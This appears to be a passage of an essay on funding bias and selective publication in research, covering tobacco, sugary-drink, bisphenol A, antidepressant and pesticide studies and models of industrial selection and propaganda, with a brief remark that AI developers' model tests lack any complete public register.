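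Barnes and Bero counted authors as affiliated if they had taken industry money or joined industry-sponsored activities. Companies may have sought out scientists who already doubted the danger, which would be industrial selection, so the count can't show that money changed anyone's mind. But an official who relied on reviews by affiliated authors would have been badly misled either way.

*Financial Conflicts of Interest and Reporting Bias* (Bes-Rastrollo, Schulze and colleagues, 2013) did a similar count for systematic reviews of whether sugary drinks cause weight gain. It covered 17 reviews but counted 18 conclusions, because one review reached different conclusions for adults and children. Two researchers classified the conclusions without knowing who had funded the reviews. Five of the six reviews with industry ties found no clear link with weight gain, compared with two of the 12 conclusions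 in the other reviews. The five had ties to Coca-Cola, PepsiCo, the sugar company Tate & Lyle, or trade bodies for sugar and soft drinks. The sixth had ties to an Institute for Public Health and Water Research.

With so few reviews, the size of the gap is very uncertain. The "no clear link" category also included reviews that called the evidence insufficient, so part of the disagreement may have been about how much proof to demand. Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues acknowledged that the independent researchers could have been biased instead, through prejudice or because journals prefer positive findings. They thought this less likely, partly because the two largest and best trials in children supported a link.

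The pattern also appears in laboratory work on bisphenol A, a chemical used in hard plastics and the linings of food cans. *An extensive new literature concerning low-dose effects of bisphenol A* (2005) counted 115 published animal studies of low doses, of which 94 reported significant effects. None of the industry-funded studies did, compared with more than 90 percent of the government-funded ones.

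| Studies compared | Conclusion that suits the industry | Studies with industry ties or funding | Other studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews of second-hand smoke | Not harmful | 29 of 31 | 10 of 75 |
| Reviews of sugary drinks | No clear link with weight gain | 5 of 6 | 2 of 12 |
| Animal studies of low-dose bisphenol A | No significant effect | 11 of 11 | 10 of 104 |

The 2005 paper also gives reasons for the gap in bisphenol A results. Some industry-funded studies ignored the results of their positive controls, which are animals given a substance already known to cause the effect. If those animals do not respond, the experiment cannot detect the effect, so a finding of no effect from bisphenol A means little. Many of the studies that found no effect also used a strain of rat unsuitable for testing responses to oestrogen, the hormone that bisphenol A imitates. Other scientists can check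 these faults. The count of studies alone would be weaker evidence, because journals' preference for positive findings may have inflated the number of government-funded studies reporting an effect, and a significant effect in a mouse does not always mean harm to people.

If companies just did better research, the direction of their findings should not depend on what they sell. Artificial sweeteners allow a small test of this, because sweetener makers and their competitors want opposite answers. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* compared reviews of artificially sweetened drinks and body weight. Results favoured the sweeteners in three of the four reviews sponsored by sweetener companies, and in one of the 23 without industry sponsorship. All four reviews sponsored by competitors were unfavourable. Most reviews in every group had a high risk of bias,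 so the risk-of-bias ratings could not explain the difference. In a *Correction* to the study, Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero (2020) also grouped reviews by whether their authors had a financial conflict of interest with the food industry. Conclusions were favourable in 18 of 22 reviews whose authors had a conflict, and in one of nine whose authors had none.

### Whether the difference is bias

A drug company can drop weak drugs early and pay for large trials mainly of those it expects to succeed, while a public agency may fund a trial precisely because doctors are unsure about a treatment. Sponsored trials would then succeed more often even if everybody ran them perfectly. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials (92 percent) that only companies had funded, and in 85 of 106 with mixed funding.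 The 92 percent success rate could come from companies picking good drugs, from slanted trials, or from doctors citing successful trials more.

Companies may also ask different questions. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses a survey of research on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. Among the intervention studies, in which researchers change what people consume, none of the 16 funded only by industry had an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the other 19. But a dairy company that tests whether milk strengthens bones and a university that tests whether it raises cholesterol could reach opposite conclusions about milk without either being biased.

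One way round this is to compare only trials of the same treatment. In *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, Nejstgaard, Laursen, Lundh and colleagues (2023) pooled eight studies that had done so, covering 2,725 trials. They found no clear difference between the benefits reported by commercially funded trials and by other trials. The overall ratio was 0.95, with an interval of 0.85 to 1.06, where a ratio below 1 means that commercially funded trials reported larger benefits.

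They also separated the studies by what each had examined, as they had planned in advance. Studies of who paid gave a ratio of 1.06, which again was not clearly different from 1. Studies of whether the funder could influence the trial gave 0.88, with an interval of 0.79 to 0.97, meaning that trials funders could influence exaggerated benefits by about 12 percent on average. This suggests that control over the research matters more than money alone. Nejstgaard and colleagues asked for confirmation because their results differed from earlier research.

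A larger project, COMFIT, has assembled data on 4,936 trials. In *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues reported a preliminary ratio of 0.90 (interval 0.84 to 0.96) from about a fifth of the data. More than a third of the trials in the database had not reported who funded them, which limits any such comparison.

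These effects are on a different scale from the Cochrane figures, which is why they look small beside them. Nejstgaard and colleagues measured how much benefit a trial reported, while Lundh and colleagues counted how many studies had favourable results. If a drug's true advantage is slight, exaggerating it by only 10 percent may be enough to turn an inconclusive trial into a favourable one.

### The same drugs under different sponsors

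Different sponsors often pay for trials of the same two drugs. The economist Tamar Oostrom (2024) compared the results of such trials in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*. For example, Wyeth, which launched the antidepressant Effexor in 1993, was the only funder of 14 trials that compared it with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of those trials, but in only one of the three with other funding.

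Oostrom started from two large reviews whose authors had searched for all double-blind trials, published or not, of 21 antidepressants and 14 antipsychotics. The main analysis used 509 published trials with 1,215 arms (groups of patients who all receive the same treatment).

Oostrom then marked an arm as sponsored if the drug's maker or marketer had funded the trial, had ties to one of its authors, or had supplied the data through its website. A single trial could therefore contain both sponsored and unsponsored arms. Oostrom measured the effectiveness of antidepressants by the share of patients whose depression score fell by at least half, normally after eight weeks, and that of antipsychotics by the average improvement on a symptom scale. Oostrom converted both measures to a common scale and usually compared each drug with a placebo or, if the trial had none, with the least effective arm.

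Calculating the sponsorship effect for any one pair takes two subtractions. In trials of the antidepressant paroxetine sponsored by its maker or marketer, 47 percent of patients responded to paroxetine and 31 percent to placebo, a gap of 16 percentage points. In the other trials, 25 percent responded to paroxetine and 23 percent to placebo, a gap of 2 points. The sponsorship effect for paroxetine against placebo is the difference between the two gaps, or 14 points. Subtracting the placebo response first removes the effect of anything that changes response rates equally in both arms, such as patients getting better on their own.

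To combine all the pairs, Oostrom estimated an equation of this form:

effectiveness = α + β × sponsored + γ × controls + (effect of this drug in this pair) + error

"Sponsored" is 1 for a sponsored arm and 0 otherwise, and the controls are the year of publication and the rating scale. The term for each drug in each pair accounts for how well that drug usually does against the other, such as Effexor against Prozac, so β depends only on differences between trials that tested the same two treatments.

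Oostrom found that β, the effect of sponsorship, was 0.17 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.27. This was about half of the average arm's advantage, which was 0.35. A sponsored drug was also 10 percentage points more likely to do significantly better than the other arms; the average likelihood was 24 percent.

The effect was 0.25 among pairs of drugs that only companies had tested and 0.16 among pairs where some trials had no company funding. Oostrom's explanation is that rival companies each favour their own drug, whereas a university has no reason to favour either. The difference makes it hard to attribute the effect to companies' skill at running trials, since rivals presumably have similar skills.

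For antipsychotics alone, the estimate was 0.09 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The overall estimate fell to 0.10 when Oostrom gave larger trials more weight. Psychiatric trials also rely on a doctor's rating of the patient, which leaves more room for judgement than a laboratory test, so the effect may be smaller for other kinds of drug.

Oostrom's results also show that the objection about better products is partly right, because companies funded trials of more effective drugs than governments and universities did. But companies also tested their drugs against weaker competitors, which is a reason for suspicion. A simple count of favourable trials by funder can't separate these two differences from any effect of sponsorship itself.

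### How much unpublished trials explain

Sponsored trials were more likely to be published when the sponsor's drug had done well. This tendency was much weaker among unsponsored arms. To see how much of the sponsorship effect came from selective publication, Oostrom added the 77 unpublished trials with available results. Counting each of them once reduced the effect by about 20 percent.

Many other trials had probably never surfaced. Of 163 similar antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, Oostrom's sample contained results for only 23 percent, or roughly one in four. If there were actually four unpublished trials for every known one, the sponsorship effect would fall by about half. If the sample contained only a quarter of all trials, and all the missing ones resembled the known unpublished trials, the effect would fall by about 90 percent.

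The 90 percent figure is rough. Oostrom had to count each known unpublished trial 19 times to reach it, and nobody knows whether the missing trials had similar results. Selective publication could account for between about a fifth and nearly all of the sponsorship effect. Regulators' files on antidepressants allow a more direct check, because they include trials that companies never published.

Trial design seemed to matter less. Oostrom looked at the number of patients, the length of the trial, the dose, and the patients' age, sex, severity of illness and dropout rate. Together these explained about 4 percent of the effect, but the uncertainty interval ran from below zero to 45 percent, so design could still account for almost half. The data also lacked some features that might matter, such as how closely staff monitored patients.

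The sponsorship effect shrank after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials before enrolling patients. This is consistent with selective publication being a main cause, although other reporting rules and practices changed in the same years.

### Judging the method or the funder

One response is that readers should judge a study by its method and ignore who paid for it, because a well-run trial is sound whoever funded it. University researchers also have careers to advance and theories to defend. The Cochrane figures partly support this view, because sponsored trials did at least as well as others on the standard ratings. A regulator who dismissed every sponsored study might have almost no evidence for judging a new product. Even Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues, who think industry money has biased reviews of sugary drinks, agree that nutrition research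 would be worse off without it.

Lundh and colleagues interpreted the same ratings differently. If sponsored trials score as well as others but still report more favourable results, the ratings must be missing something. The ratings assess how researchers carried out a study, but not the earlier choices of what to investigate and what to compare it with, or the later decision whether to publish.

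Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* gives an example of sponsors influencing which questions researchers study. The Center for Indoor Air Research, which tobacco companies had founded, sent some proposals to outside scientists for review. Of the projects it funded this way, 70 percent examined indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. A reviewer could have rated the methods of every one of those studies highly without noticing how few of them dealt with the sponsors' product.

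Sponsors can also gain from the choice of outcome. A surrogate outcome is a measurement, such as cholesterol level, that stands in for a clinical outcome patients care about, such as having a heart attack. Even a trial that measures cholesterol accurately may not show whether a drug prevents heart attacks. *The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials* examined trials from 2013 to 2015. For surrogate outcomes, the odds ratio for a favourable result was 3.72 in trials with for-profit funding and 1.62 in those with nonprofit funding. For clinical outcomes, the odds ratios were much closer, at 1.50 and 1.27.

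Regulators' own checks on method have the same weakness. *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* criticizes agencies for declaring bisphenol A safe based mainly on a few industry-funded studies. Those studies followed Good Laboratory Practice, a set of rules on how laboratories plan, run and record their tests. The rules make it harder to fake data, but a laboratory can follow all of them and still use a strain of rat that is unsuitable for the test.

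Even a careful reader can't detect some problems from the published paper. Bero describes a Japanese study that tobacco companies funded to cast doubt on Hirayama's finding about the wives of smokers. A tobacco industry law firm managed the project and an industry scientist supervised it, but the published paper named only an industry consultant as its author. The acknowledgements mentioned tobacco money but not who had done what. E. Yano, one of the original Japanese investigators, had kept the data and later reported that the published analysis left some of it out. The conclusion changed when all the data were included.

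A better check on method would also cover whether the comparison was fair, whether the outcome mattered to patients, and whether the company had run other trials that it never published. Knowing who funded a study is a good reason to check these things, but it doesn't settle them for that study. Suppose that half of all independent studies favour a product, and that sponsorship alone causes the whole of Cochrane's relative risk of 1.27. About 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would then be favourable. Of those, 50 would have been favourable whoever had paid and 14 would be favourable because of the sponsorship, but the counts can't be used to identify those 14. If selective publication is the main cause, there may not be 14 faulty studies. Every published trial could be accurate, and readers would still be misled if they assumed that no other trials had been run.

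## Comparing regulators' files with published studies

Oostrom could only estimate how many antidepressant trials were never published, because journals have no record of them. Regulators' archives may include these trials, so researchers can check whether each trial in an archive was published and, if it was, compare the article with the official record.

The FDA's archive suits this kind of check. A company has to register every trial it intends to use in an application. The protocol must state in advance how the company will analyse the data and which measurement, called the primary outcome, will decide whether the drug worked. The company must then report its results by those methods and hand over the raw data, which FDA statisticians reanalyse. It therefore can't easily hide a failed trial from the agency or switch to a more flattering measurement after seeing the results.

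### Antidepressants

Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the published studies. Erick Turner had previously reviewed drugs for the agency. The files covered 74 industry-sponsored trials with 12,564 patients. If the researchers could not find an article about a trial, they asked the drug's maker, and finally sent the company a certified letter with a deadline for replying.

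The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials (51 percent) positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, three appeared in journals as unsuccessful, 11 appeared as successful, and 22 never appeared. A doctor who read all 51 published articles would have thought that 94 percent of the trials had succeeded.

The drugs also looked more effective in the journals. Turner and colleagues measured each drug's advantage over placebo in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally considered small and 0.5 medium. The average was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher. For individual drugs, the journal figure was 11 to 69 percent higher.

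By a rough calculation, leaving out unpublished trials accounts for a little more than half of the exaggeration. The FDA's figures give an average effect of 0.37 for the published trials and 0.15 for the unpublished ones, so omitting the latter raises the overall average from 0.31 to 0.37. The rest of the rise, to 0.41, comes from articles that reported larger effects than the FDA found in the same trials.

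In each of the 11 trials with a changed message, the drug failed on its primary outcome, and the article presented a different, favourable result as the main one. Nine of the articles omitted the failed outcome. If a trial measures ten unrelated outcomes of a drug that does nothing, the usual 5 percent test gives about a 22 percent chance that at least one will significantly favour the drug. The chance would be lower in these trials because measures of depression overlap, but a company that can choose its main result after the trial still has several opportunities to find a favourable one.

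Each drug still beat placebo when Turner and colleagues pooled its trials, including the unpublished ones, and a single failed trial may have been due to chance. The researchers excluded articles that covered several trials, so they may have counted a few trials as unpublished that had appeared only in such articles. They also addressed the objection that badly run trials do not deserve publication. They replied that well-funded companies had designed these trials to international guidelines, and that the patients who took part were owed a public explanation.

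*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013.

| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Positive, and published as positive | 37 of 38 | 15 of 15 |
| Not positive, and published as such | 3 of 36 | 7 of 15 |
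| Not positive, but published as positive | 11 of 36 | 2 of 15 |
| Not positive, and unpublished | 22 of 36 | 6 of 15 |
| Average effect in the FDA's data | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Average effect in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

Journals openly reported almost half of the newer drugs' unsuccessful trials, compared with about a tenth of the older drugs'. (The 2022 paper counts 4 of 37 for the older group instead of 3 of 36, which hardly affects the comparison.) The exaggeration of the average effect fell by half, from 0.10 to 0.05. It disappeared in a second analysis limited to doses the FDA had unambiguously approved, but that analysis leaves out some of the failures because the FDA approves the doses that did well.

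The eight trials that were not openly reported in journals all tested one of two drugs, vilazodone or desvenlafaxine. The FDA's file on vilazodone contained two positive trials and five negative ones, and journals published only the two positive ones. The drug's average effect was 0.28 in the journals and 0.16 in the FDA's data. For desvenlafaxine, one negative trial went unpublished, and a single article combined two others. The article used a different method from the planned one to handle patients who had dropped out, and its abstract reported a significant benefit. The separate results for each trial, which were not significant, appeared on the fifth page of the results section. When Turner and colleagues combined the FDA's figures for the two trials, the benefit was not significant.

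Journals reported every trial of the two newest drugs openly, including five unsuccessful ones. But the study covered only four drugs, so the improvement could reflect the habits of particular companies. Journals and US law had begun to require trial registration by then, though Turner and colleagues thought lawsuits and publicity about antidepressants might have brought substantial improvement even without these requirements.

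Both studies examined only whether the drugs worked. Turner and colleagues mention their earlier research on the older antidepressants, which found that journal articles often reported serious adverse events incompletely or in ways that didn't match the FDA's information. Similar comparisons for schizophrenia and anxiety drugs also found that journal articles exaggerated the benefits, but by less than for antidepressants.

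### Pesticide studies missing from European files

The FDA had a fuller record of the antidepressant trials than journals did, but a regulator's files can also have gaps. Researchers can detect selective submission if a company gave a study to one country's regulator but not another's.

Axel Mie and Christina Rudén, of Stockholm University, found such a case in the EU's review of glyphosate. Their 2022 paper, *What you don’t know can still hurt you*, described a 2001 study of glyphosate-trimesium, one form of the weedkiller, in which exposure before and after birth affected how much young rats moved. The sponsor, Syngenta, had given the study to the EPA but not to EU authorities.

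Mie and Rudén then looked for other developmental neurotoxicity studies. In these studies, a laboratory gives female rats daily doses of a substance during pregnancy and nursing, then examines their offspring's brains and tests the young rats' activity, startle response, learning and memory. *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides* (Mie and Rudén, 2023) covers 35 such studies that companies had submitted to the EPA and for which the researchers could check a corresponding EU file. Nine of the 35 (26 percent) were missing from the latest EU file, and the researchers found no justification for leaving them out.

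| Substance | Sponsor | Year of study report | Effect on EU decisions by 2023, according to Mie and Rudén |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abamectin | Syngenta | 2005, repeated 2007 | Led to lower exposure limits |
| Ethoprophos | Bayer | 2004 | Contributed to the loss of approval in 2019 |
| Pymetrozine | Syngenta | 2003 | Contributed to classification as a suspected hazard to reproduction |
| Fenamidone | Bayer | 2005 | Possible |
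| Fluazinam | Ishihara Sangyo Kaisha (ISK) | 2005 | Possible |
| Glyphosate-trimesium | Syngenta | 2001 | Possible |
| Pyridaben | Nissan Chemical | 2007 | Possible |
| Fenamiphos | Bayer | 2004 | None |
| Buprofezin | Unknown | About 2002 | Unknown |

EU authorities learned of the studies 14 to 21 years after the laboratories had done them, according to e-mc2.gr's *Pesticide firms withheld brain toxicity studies from EU regulators, study finds*, a repost of a Guardian article from June 2023. Austria, which was assessing abamectin for the EU, had to ask Syngenta for the studies, which other agencies had already used to set exposure limits. The EU's new limits are based on delayed sexual development in the young rats, and they rule out or restrict some earlier uses, such as on apples.

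Ethoprophos is an exception to those delays, because EU assessors had already evaluated Bayer's study in 2005, but they missed what turned out to be its most important result. They reported no effect on the offspring's behaviour, whereas a US evaluation of the same study, completed that January, had found abnormal activity in young males at every dose. When another company, AMVAC, applied to renew the approval in 2016, it summarised seven other studies of reproduction and development but left this one out. EFSA noticed the omission in 2017, and eventually adopted the US conclusion after Mie and Rudén drew attention to that conclusion.

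The data from the study of fluazinam, a fungicide, may also have needed re-analysis. In *Scientists warn*, Bergqvist (2026) announced a re-analysis by the Stockholm researchers, who concluded that the industry report had obscured effects on brain development. An earlier survey in northern Italy had found fluazinam on grass from 12 of 24 playgrounds near orchards and vineyards one summer. The survey shows that children could come into contact with it, but not that it had harmed any of them.

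### The companies' replies

Syngenta said that it had done the abamectin studies for its US application, that the EU did not require them at the time, and that they provided no new toxicological information. An EFSA spokesperson said the agency had used the studies to set safety levels for consumers and for people who apply the pesticide.

In its *Public Statement on Developmental Neurotoxicity Studies*, Bayer said that it had always complied with EU rules and that its three studies would not have changed the authorities' assessments. It had applied for approval of ethoprophos and fenamiphos in 2002, before those studies were complete, and passed all its studies to AMVAC when it sold the two products in 2010. It also said it had told EU authorities that the fenamidone study existed. Bayer denies that its ethoprophos study contributed to the ban. According to the official decision, assessors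 could not complete their evaluation of the risk to brain development, and there were other reasons for the ban, including a high risk to birds.

The timing of Bayer's applications may explain why the first EU files lacked two of the studies, but it doesn't explain why AMVAC's renewal files also lacked them. AMVAC asked to be excused from any requirement for a developmental neurotoxicity study of fenamiphos, although one had existed for more than a decade. When a product had changed owners, Mie and Rudén could not tell whether the study's sponsor had failed to inform the new applicant or the applicant had left the study out.

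ISK said it had submitted its fluazinam study in 2020 and had no duty to do so earlier. Nissan said it had submitted its pyridaben study in February 2023.

The legal dispute is about who decides whether a study is relevant. EU rules do not require a developmental neurotoxicity study for every pesticide, but for three decades they have required applicants to provide "a full and unbiased report of the studies conducted" or justify an omission. Germany's risk assessment agency, the BfR, agreed in its *Study on the transparent approval of plant protection products* (2023) that such studies are not a standard requirement, but said that companies should submit all the studies they have.

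At a European Parliament hearing in July 2023, Claire Bury, a senior Commission official, said the companies had breached their legal obligations. She also said that none of the studies would have been a "decisive factor" in the EU's decisions, according to *‘Outrageous’: MEPs condemn pesticide companies for withholding toxicity data* (2023), a Guardian article reposted by VAN. No EU country was known to have penalised a company for withholding a study.

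Even if Bury was right about the decisions, there is good reason not to let companies judge relevance for themselves, because regulators can interpret results more strictly. In six cases, Mie and Rudén could compare the highest dose that the testing laboratory considered harmless to the offspring with the one that government agencies derived from the same study. The agencies chose a lower dose in four cases. In a fifth case, they agreed on the dose but identified a more serious effect at higher doses.

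### What the comparisons can establish

Matching each trial to its own article avoids the main weakness of comparing studies by funder, because both records describe the same drug and the same patients. In the antidepressant trials, 51 percent were positive according to the FDA's files, but 94 percent of those published in journals appeared positive. That gap must have come from which trials were published and how their results were reported.

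Turner and colleagues could not tell from the files whether failed trials went unpublished because companies never wrote them up or because journals rejected them. Since industry had sponsored every trial, they also could not say whether university researchers would have published their own failures more readily.

Pesticide companies submit studies directly to regulators, without going through a journal editor, so the missing European studies are easier to attribute to the sponsors or applicants. The motive is less clear. Turner and colleagues showed that publication depended heavily on the result, but Mie and Rudén did not test whether the nine missing studies had found more harm than the 26 that companies submitted. The companies might have left out studies because they had done them for US regulators, although that would not explain why so many similar studies did reach the EU. The sample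 is also small and covers one type of test, so the 26 percent figure may not hold for other safety studies.

Neither kind of comparison can find a study that no regulator received. Mie and Rudén would also have missed any study that a company gave to the EU but not to the United States. Both methods also miss harm that nobody tested for. According to a 2020 estimate that Mie and Rudén cite, laboratories had tested only about 165 chemicals for developmental neurotoxicity under the official guidelines.

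### A complete list of studies

To find every missing study, an outsider needs a list of all the studies companies began, compiled before anyone knew the results. A list of titles would have revealed the 22 unpublished antidepressant trials. To identify the 11 trials published with a changed message, the researchers also needed to know each trial's planned primary outcome.

Mie and Rudén suggest that pesticide regulators could build such a list from existing records. Laboratories that follow Good Laboratory Practice keep lists of ongoing and finished studies, which government inspectors examine. Regulators could compare those lists with companies' applications and ask for any missing studies, including those a company stopped early. This would find studies that no regulator had received, which exchanging files with the EPA cannot do. Exchanging files would still be a useful start. EFSA's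 director told the hearing that a systematic, automated exchange with the United States would be welcome, according to Kottmayer's *ENVI holds hearing on disclosing pesticide toxicity*.

Older studies will matter for many years, even though companies have had to notify EFSA of new ones in advance since March 2021. Mie and Rudén counted 318 active substances approved in the EU, of which only four had first been approved in the previous five years. Companies seeking renewal do not generally repeat old studies.

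There appears to be no equivalent list for tests of frontier AI models. A developer can test many versions of a model under different settings, and outsiders have no full record to compare with its system card. Unlike a redaction, an omitted test leaves no sign that something is missing. Compiling a list would be harder than for drug trials, because a developer can run automated tests every day, and somebody would have to decide which count as separate studies and which are routine checks.

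## Mathematical models of how true results can mislead

Accurate studies can add up to a false picture even when everyone can read them. A complete list of studies would show outsiders what a company had left out, but they could still be misled. Philosophers and economists have built mathematical models of several ways this can happen. A company can fund scientists whose methods already suit it, or publicise only the convenient results from other people's work. It can also choose a test that many bad products will pass, or submit products it knows to be bad because an occasional approval pays for the failures.

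A researcher builds such a model by writing down assumptions and working out what follows from them, either with algebra or by simulating an imaginary scientific community many times. These models can show that honest scientists and careful officials may still reach a false conclusion, but measuring how often this happens takes real data, such as the comparisons of studies with different funders.

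### Industrial selection

Irregular heartbeats often precede sudden cardiac death, so around 1980 many cardiologists expected that suppressing them with drugs would save lives. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who had proposed the idea, warned in 1979 that the drugs could make an irregular heartbeat worse, and thought that most patients with one needed no treatment. Cardiologists around Harvard tested the drugs by counting deaths, which took years. Others, including Joel Morganroth and R. A. Winkle, measured whether a drug suppressed the irregular beats, which took days or weeks and cost far less.

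Drug companies funded researchers who used the quicker measure, suppression of irregular beats. The manufacturers arranged for Morganroth to chair their conference on how the FDA should evaluate these drugs, where one speaker argued that counting deaths was "unreasonably expensive". After Winkle later identified potentially deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts. The researchers who kept their funding published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on FDA advisory panels. Suppression of irregular beats gradually became the usual measure of success, even among researchers without industry money.

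In 1989, a large randomised trial that counted deaths found that the drugs made patients much more likely to die. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands.

In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, Holman and Bruner (2017) argue that the companies did not need to corrupt anyone. Morganroth had recommended the same methods before he worked with industry, and several industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. To address the objection that the money must have influenced these researchers without their noticing, Holman and Bruner built a model in which funding cannot affect a scientist's judgement.

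In one simulation, a community of 20 scientists compares a drug with no treatment. The drug lowers patients' recovery rate from 50 percent to 45 percent.

1. Each scientist has a method, which determines how often each option appears to succeed when that scientist tests it. The apparent rates vary around the true ones, so a few methods make the drug look better than no treatment.
2. In each round, scientists run trials of whichever option they currently think is better. They share the results with colleagues, and everyone updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence.
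3. The company looks for scientists whose methods exaggerate the drug's success rate by more than a set margin, such as 3 percentage points. It pays for them to run more trials.
4. From time to time a scientist leaves, and a newcomer adopts the method of someone already in the field. Scientists who run more trials are proportionally more likely to pass on their methods, much as productive researchers train more students.

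A simplified calculation shows why this shifts the field. Suppose each of the 20 scientists runs 75 trials of the drug per round. Five use a method that makes the drug appear to succeed 55 percent of the time, and the other 15 get the true figure of 45 percent. The company then pays for each of the five to run 100 extra trials per round.

| | Scientists using the favourable method | Their share of all trials | Drug's success rate in all trials combined |
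|---|---|---|---|
| Before company funding | 5 of 20 | 25% | 47.5% |
| When funding starts | 5 of 20 | 44% | 49.4% |
| After some scientists have left and newcomers have joined | 10 of 20 | 70% | 52.0% |

Without the funding, about a quarter of newcomers would learn the favourable method, so its share of the field would stay roughly constant. Once the funding starts, about 44 percent of newcomers learn it, and its share grows. By the last row, anyone who combined all the trials would conclude that the drug works better than no treatment, although no scientist has changed methods or misreported a result.

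In Holman and Bruner's simulations, even modest funding from a company made the community considerably less likely to settle on the better option. The effect depends on scientists using different methods, productive scientists gaining influence, and the company being able to choose whom to fund. If all scientists used the same method, the company would gain nothing by choosing among them. The model leaves out decisive experiments, such as the 1989 trial, that can discredit a method.

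*Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2023) points out that Holman and Bruner's model unrealistically assumes the company knows from the start how far each scientist's method favours the drug. The paper simulates a company that has to learn this by funding scientists and seeing what they report. The company could still move the community to the wrong conclusion, and did so more easily when scientists' methods varied more. This result is awkward for philosophers who recommend a variety of methods as a protection against bias.

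Public funding can make the problem worse. Holman and Bruner added a public agency to their model that funded the most productive scientists. Many of those scientists were productive because the company had already paid them, so the agency amplified the company's choice. The community did much better when the agency ignored company-funded trials when it judged productivity.

To do that, a real agency would need to know who paid for which work, and Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto note that researchers' disclosures are often unreliable. In their model, a funder that chose scientists at random made it harder for the company to mislead the field. Real grant lotteries usually admit only proposals that have passed a quality check. The idea needs more testing because the model did not include a merit-based agency for comparison or the possible drawbacks of a lottery.

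Standard advice on industry money, such as guaranteeing researchers' freedom to publish and protecting whistleblowers, is meant to preserve the integrity of individual scientists. It would have done little in the case of the heart drugs, where the researchers' integrity was not the problem.

### Selective sharing

A company can also mislead officials without funding any research, because some independent studies will favour its product by chance. Suppose half of all people develop a symptom anyway, and a product raises the rate to 60 percent. A study of 100 users has only about a 3 percent chance of finding 50 cases or fewer, and therefore no excess. A study of ten users has about a 37 percent chance of finding five cases or fewer.

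If ten teams each study ten users, three or four of them will typically find no excess, and there is a 99 percent chance that at least one will. The company can then publicise those studies. A single study of all 100 users would probably have given the company nothing to publicise.

For example, the ten teams might find 8, 8, 7, 7, 6, 6, 5, 5, 4 and 4 cases. An official starts out thinking the product is equally likely to be harmless or to raise the rate to 60 percent. If the product is harmful, a user is 1.2 times as likely to have the symptom (0.6 divided by 0.5) and 0.8 times as likely not to have it (0.4 divided by 0.5). With all ten studies, the official sees 60 cases among 100 people. The odds that the product is harmful are then 1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰, or about 7.5 to 1, a probability of 88 percent.

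The company sends only the last four studies, with 18 cases among 40 people. The same calculation, 1.2¹⁸ × 0.8²², gives odds of about 0.2 to 1, or a 16 percent probability that the product is harmful. The official has reasoned correctly from accurate data but is now fairly confident that a harmful product is safe.

Reading all ten studies may not fully protect the official either. If the official later hears about the four convenient ones again and mistakes them for new evidence, the official's estimate of the probability of harm falls from 88 to 60 percent.

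The model in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* applies this idea to a whole community. Scientists compare an established option with a new one that is slightly better, share their results and update their beliefs. Policy makers start out sceptical of the new option and do no experiments, but hear from some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every scientist's results and shows the policy makers only those that favour the old option. In many of the simulations, the scientists all became more than 99 percent confident that the new option was better, while the policy makers became nearly certain of the opposite.

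Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner describe the average change in a policy maker's belief with a simple equation:

belief next round = belief this round × effect of the scientists × effect of the propagandist

The policy maker's belief is the probability they give to the truth. On average, the scientists' effect on it is greater than 1 and the propagandist's is less than 1. If the product of the two effects is greater than 1, the propagandist only delays the policy maker in reaching the truth. If it is less than 1, the policy maker becomes more wrong each round, so a long scientific debate makes things worse.

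The propagandist was least effective when the true difference between the options was large, when each study was large, and when policy makers consulted many scientists. With large enough studies, the propagandist had almost no influence. But if the number of scientists grew and policy makers still listened to only a few of them, the additional research just gave the propagandist more chance results to choose from.

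Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner also simulated a propagandist who runs experiments and publishes only the convenient results. The best strategy was to make each experiment as small as possible. In the earlier example, a company with 1,000 volunteers could run 1,000 one-person studies and publish only the 400 or so in which the symptom did not appear. A single study of all 1,000 would almost certainly reveal the harm. Still, the researchers concluded that a propagandist can often do better by sharing other people's results, which costs less and arouses less suspicion.

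People without a stake in the product can have a similar effect. When a simulated journalist reported one result for each side in every round, policy makers still approached the truth, but much more slowly than when the journalist reported every result.

These results assume that policy makers take each study at face value and never ask why it reached them. Suppose the official in the earlier example knows that ten studies exist and that the company forwards every study that finds no excess. The other six must then have found an excess. Without seeing their figures, the official can work out that the product is about 82 percent likely to be harmful, close to the 88 percent they would reach by reading all ten studies. So even a list of studies without their findings can correct most of the error if officials know how the company chooses what to send. In practice, officials may not know the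 company's rule, or even that someone has selected the evidence.

Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner recommend that funders pay for a few large studies instead of many small ones, or that scientists combine small studies before publishing them. They also want universities to give more credit for a large study that finds nothing than for several small, surprising ones.

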